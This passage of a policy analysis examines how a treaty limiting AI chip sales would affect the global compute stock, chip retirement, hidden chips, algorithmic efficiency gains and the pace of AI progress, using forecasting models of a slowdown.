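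As in the war scenario, these percentages assume that the baseline reaches 2.1 billion H100e at the end of 2030, which is doubtful. If the baseline grows more slowly and reaches only 890 million, holding sales at their starting rate causes a shortfall of 50 per cent and a delay of 16 months. The shortfall from a complete halt drops to 85 per cent, but the delay is still three years.

### When the old chips wear out

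During a halt, the stock shrinks as chips fail or become too costly to run, but slowly at first because most chips are new. If every chip lasts L years, the share of the starting stock retired after t years is e^(−g(L − t)). The table shows this share for a five-year life and the number of new chips needed to keep the stock constant.

| Year | Share retired by the end of the year | New chips needed that year (million H100e) | Compared with sales before the limit |
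|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3 | 3% |
| 2 | 6% | 5 | 4% |
| 3 | 16% | 13 | 10% |
| 4 | 40% | 32 | 26% |
| 5 | 100% | 80 | 65% |

A rule that allowed only replacements would therefore stop almost all sales for the first two years. If governments also let the stock grow by 10 per cent of its starting size, sales in the first year would still be 86 per cent lower than before the limit. In the fifth year, factories would suddenly have to make two thirds as many chips as before the limit, after years of having little reason to keep their AI production lines. Governments could avoid this sudden increase by allowing some replacements early.

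The five-year life is an assumption. If chips lasted three years, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, owners would retire 40 per cent of the stock within two years. They would probably try to keep scarce chips running longer, but the draft treaty would make repairs harder because it bans salvaging parts from broken chips without permission.

Retirements also limit the stock when sales stay constant. With a five-year chip life, the stock can't exceed five years of sales, about 607 million H100e, or 4.6 times its starting size.

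### Hidden chips and better algorithms

The United States and China would each suspect the other of hiding chips. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 H100e would be easy to find from their buildings and power supply, and those with 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure about 1,000 H100e and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. Inspectors could also use sales records, interviews and whistleblowers. The treaty gives countries 120 days to register every group of more than 16 H100e. That deadline is probably unrealistic, because Scher and colleagues expect in the appendix on finding chips that registering the smallest groups will take until the second year.

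Even a small share of undetected chips could defeat the purpose of the treaty, though it would hardly change the estimated stock. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a brief news summary, Plan A aims to track 98.5 per cent of chips. In a stock of 133 million H100e, the remaining 1.5 per cent would be 2 million, as many as China had at the end of 2025. A country that connected a twentieth of these could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in under three hours, on MIRI's figures.

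Scher and colleagues argue that searching for old chips is worthwhile even if new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. Stricter limits on sales also weaken the objection, which some people raise, that old chips will soon be outnumbered. After three years, today's chips would make up only 6 per cent of the stock in the baseline, but all of it in a halt.

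A country could also evade the limit by making better use of a few chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, training that takes 16 H100s today would take less than one H100 three years from now, and inspectors can't search every home and office. This is the main reason the treaty restricts research on algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), also from MIRI, adds that the restrictions may have to cover methods of training one model at many separate sites, because those methods would make chips harder to monitor.

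Opinions differ on how likely a sudden breakthrough is. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the invention of the transformer, the design behind current language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress. But a commenter in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argues that very large improvements that work with little computing power have been rare. If finding and testing most new algorithms requires large experiments, a limit on chips would also slow the research that could undermine it.

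Critics of Plan A have also called chip tracking a "global panopticon", an objection that Astral Codex Ten rejects. Under MIRI's threshold, few individuals would have to register anything, because few own $500,000 worth of AI chips. That exemption would disappear if better algorithms forced governments to lower the threshold to a single chip.

### When the limit ends

A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its larger groups of AI chips and its chip-making machines. A government that left in order to build superintelligence might refuse. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem and mention North Korea, which left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. They suggest stronger safeguards that aren't in the draft, such as switches that let each government permanently disable the other's chips,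 or chips that stop working unless several governments renew their licences.

How fast the stock of AI chips could grow after the limit ended would depend on the capacity of the fabs. Suppose that governments end a complete halt after three years. If capacity kept growing during the halt, perhaps because fabs made phone chips instead, sales of AI chips could return to the baseline at once. Within a year, the stock would go from 94 to 37 per cent below the baseline, and from three years to six months behind it. If capacity stood still, the stock would stay three years behind. The draft allows a limit on production partly to prevent such a rebound, but an annual limit on AI chips does little to prevent it if the same fabs can expand to make other chips.

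Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that good verification wouldn't bring the United States and China to an agreement. Plan A gives Chinese companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington would probably reject. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a large American lead as containment. About 72 per cent of the computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and 10 per cent is in China. A halt would roughly preserve that ratio, and so the American lead, unless the United States transferred chips.

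Scher and colleagues reply that governments would have the political will if their leaders understood the danger. They admit that neither government was worried enough in 2025, and propose starting with smaller steps, such as sharing information about large data centres. This answers part of Friedman's objection, since a government that fears extinction should care less about its lead. But two governments that share that fear can still disagree about what each should give up.

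### How chip growth affects AI progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model of a slowdown, which an earlier section used for OpenAI's spending plans, has two equations. The first relates the time horizon Y, the length of software tasks that AI agents complete half the time, to computing power:

Y = F(AC)

C is the computing power used to train a model, and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. Doubling A has the same effect as doubling C. The second equation describes how researchers improve the algorithms:

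dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

E is the computing power used for experiments. The parameter λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. If training and experiments each take a constant share of a company's research computing power, and Y rises as a fixed power γ of AC, then

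growth rate of Y = γ(1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research computing power

Halving the growth rate of computing power therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and take a value of 0.95 for λ/β from earlier work. With these values, the time horizon grows 0.89 times as fast as computing power, which fits OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025, when the two grew at nearly the same rate.

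To test whether γ is constant, they compared models that used the same algorithms but different amounts of training. If it is, such models should lie on a straight line on logarithmic scales. For the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families they had 30 data points, many of them time horizons inferred from other benchmarks. A single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark, and 95 per cent after they adjusted for models trained on too much or too little data for their size.

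The largest models fell somewhat below the line. If that flattening is real, a slowdown would cause longer delays, because each further gain takes more computing power. In OpenAI's case, the delay before agents can do week-long tasks would rise from two years to seven.

The model's weakest assumption is that only computing power limits research on algorithms. When Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the model, halving the growth of computing power still reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45 per cent. But AI systems that do research could change the result much more if each generation improved the next without larger experiments. The model excludes such a software-only take-off, so it can't show whether a limit on chips would prevent one.

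Under the limits above, the model implies that the stock's growth slows gradually when sales stay constant. After three years the stock is growing 28 per cent a year, about a quarter of the baseline rate on a logarithmic scale. If research keeps a constant share of the chips, the time horizon's growth rate would eventually fall to about a quarter of its baseline as well. The time horizon would then take more than two years to double, compared with seven months in the baseline, which matches the average from 2019 to 2025.

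A complete halt is harder to model, because the proportional rule applies only after growth has settled at a steady rate. On the estimates above, about half of progress comes from larger training runs, and that half would stop at once. The other half comes from better algorithms and would slow gradually. If computing power for experiments had been growing 2.5 times a year before the halt, the growth rate of A would halve after 13 months with λ = 1, or after 26 months with λ = 0.5.

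### A sudden tenfold cut

A modified version of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model covers a different case, in which an AI company suddenly loses nine tenths of its research computing power. In the model, the company's progress slows by a factor of about six, with an 80 per cent interval from 3.5 to 8.

In this version, a company's capability K is the total effective training it has done so far. K grows each year by T × S, where T is the number of operations the company uses for training that year and S is the effective training it gets from each operation, which depends on its software. A tenfold cut in T makes K grow ten times more slowly at first, but the company keeps the models it already has. As the company's software improves, K's growth rate partly recovers, until K and S grow at the same rate.

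Software also improves more slowly after the cut, because the company can run fewer experiments. Suppose that cutting computing power by a factor of k reduces research effort by a factor of k^a, and that b measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. To reach the same capability with less computing power, the company needs better software than it would otherwise have had, so it has to find more of the difficult ideas. The slowdown factor works out as

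k^((a + b)/(1 + b))

If a is 0.5 and b is 1, a tenfold cut slows progress 5.6-fold, close to the model's median. If ideas quickly become much harder to find, the slowdown approaches tenfold. If they don't become harder to find at all, the slowdown is only k^a, or about threefold when a is 0.5.

The value of a is uncertain because it comes from a poll of AI researchers, and the current pace of software progress is even more uncertain. The model may also understate the slowdown because it treats AI development as one continuous training run. Companies sometimes have to start again from scratch, which is much harder with a tenth of the chips. Unlike Whitfill and colleagues' main model, this model includes AI researchers, but it gives almost all the weight to computing power for experiments. Both models would overstate the effect of fewer chips if AI researchers could make do with small experiments.

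### Why the two models give different answers

The sixfold slowdown comes from comparing a company that keeps a tenth of its research computing power with one that keeps all of it, assuming the amount then stays constant in both cases. A halt in chip sales would leave the company with all its chips, so it would produce none of this slowdown. To get the sixfold slowdown, governments would have to destroy or switch off chips, or make companies use them for something other than research.

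Slowing the growth of computing power does little at first, but it delays later milestones more. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, if growth halves, a milestone one year away takes two years and one five years away takes ten. Cutting the amount of computing power has its full effect much sooner. A milestone that would take one year with today's computing power would take about six with a tenth of it.

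The sixfold slowdown lasts only while computing power stays low. If computing power falls tenfold and then resumes growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, it takes two and a half years to return to its old level. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the eventual delay in reaching a milestone is also two and a half years, however distant the milestone is.

The AI Futures Project's domestic option would make a one-time cut in the computing power a company can use for research. If a company had used half its computing power for research, the rule would leave it with the equivalent of 10 per cent, a fivefold cut. With the same values of a and b, its progress would be about 3.3 times slower. But if its total stock kept growing 2.5 times a year, its research would have as much computing power as before after 21 months. A limit on use therefore loses its effect over time unless governments keep tightening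 it or also limit sales.
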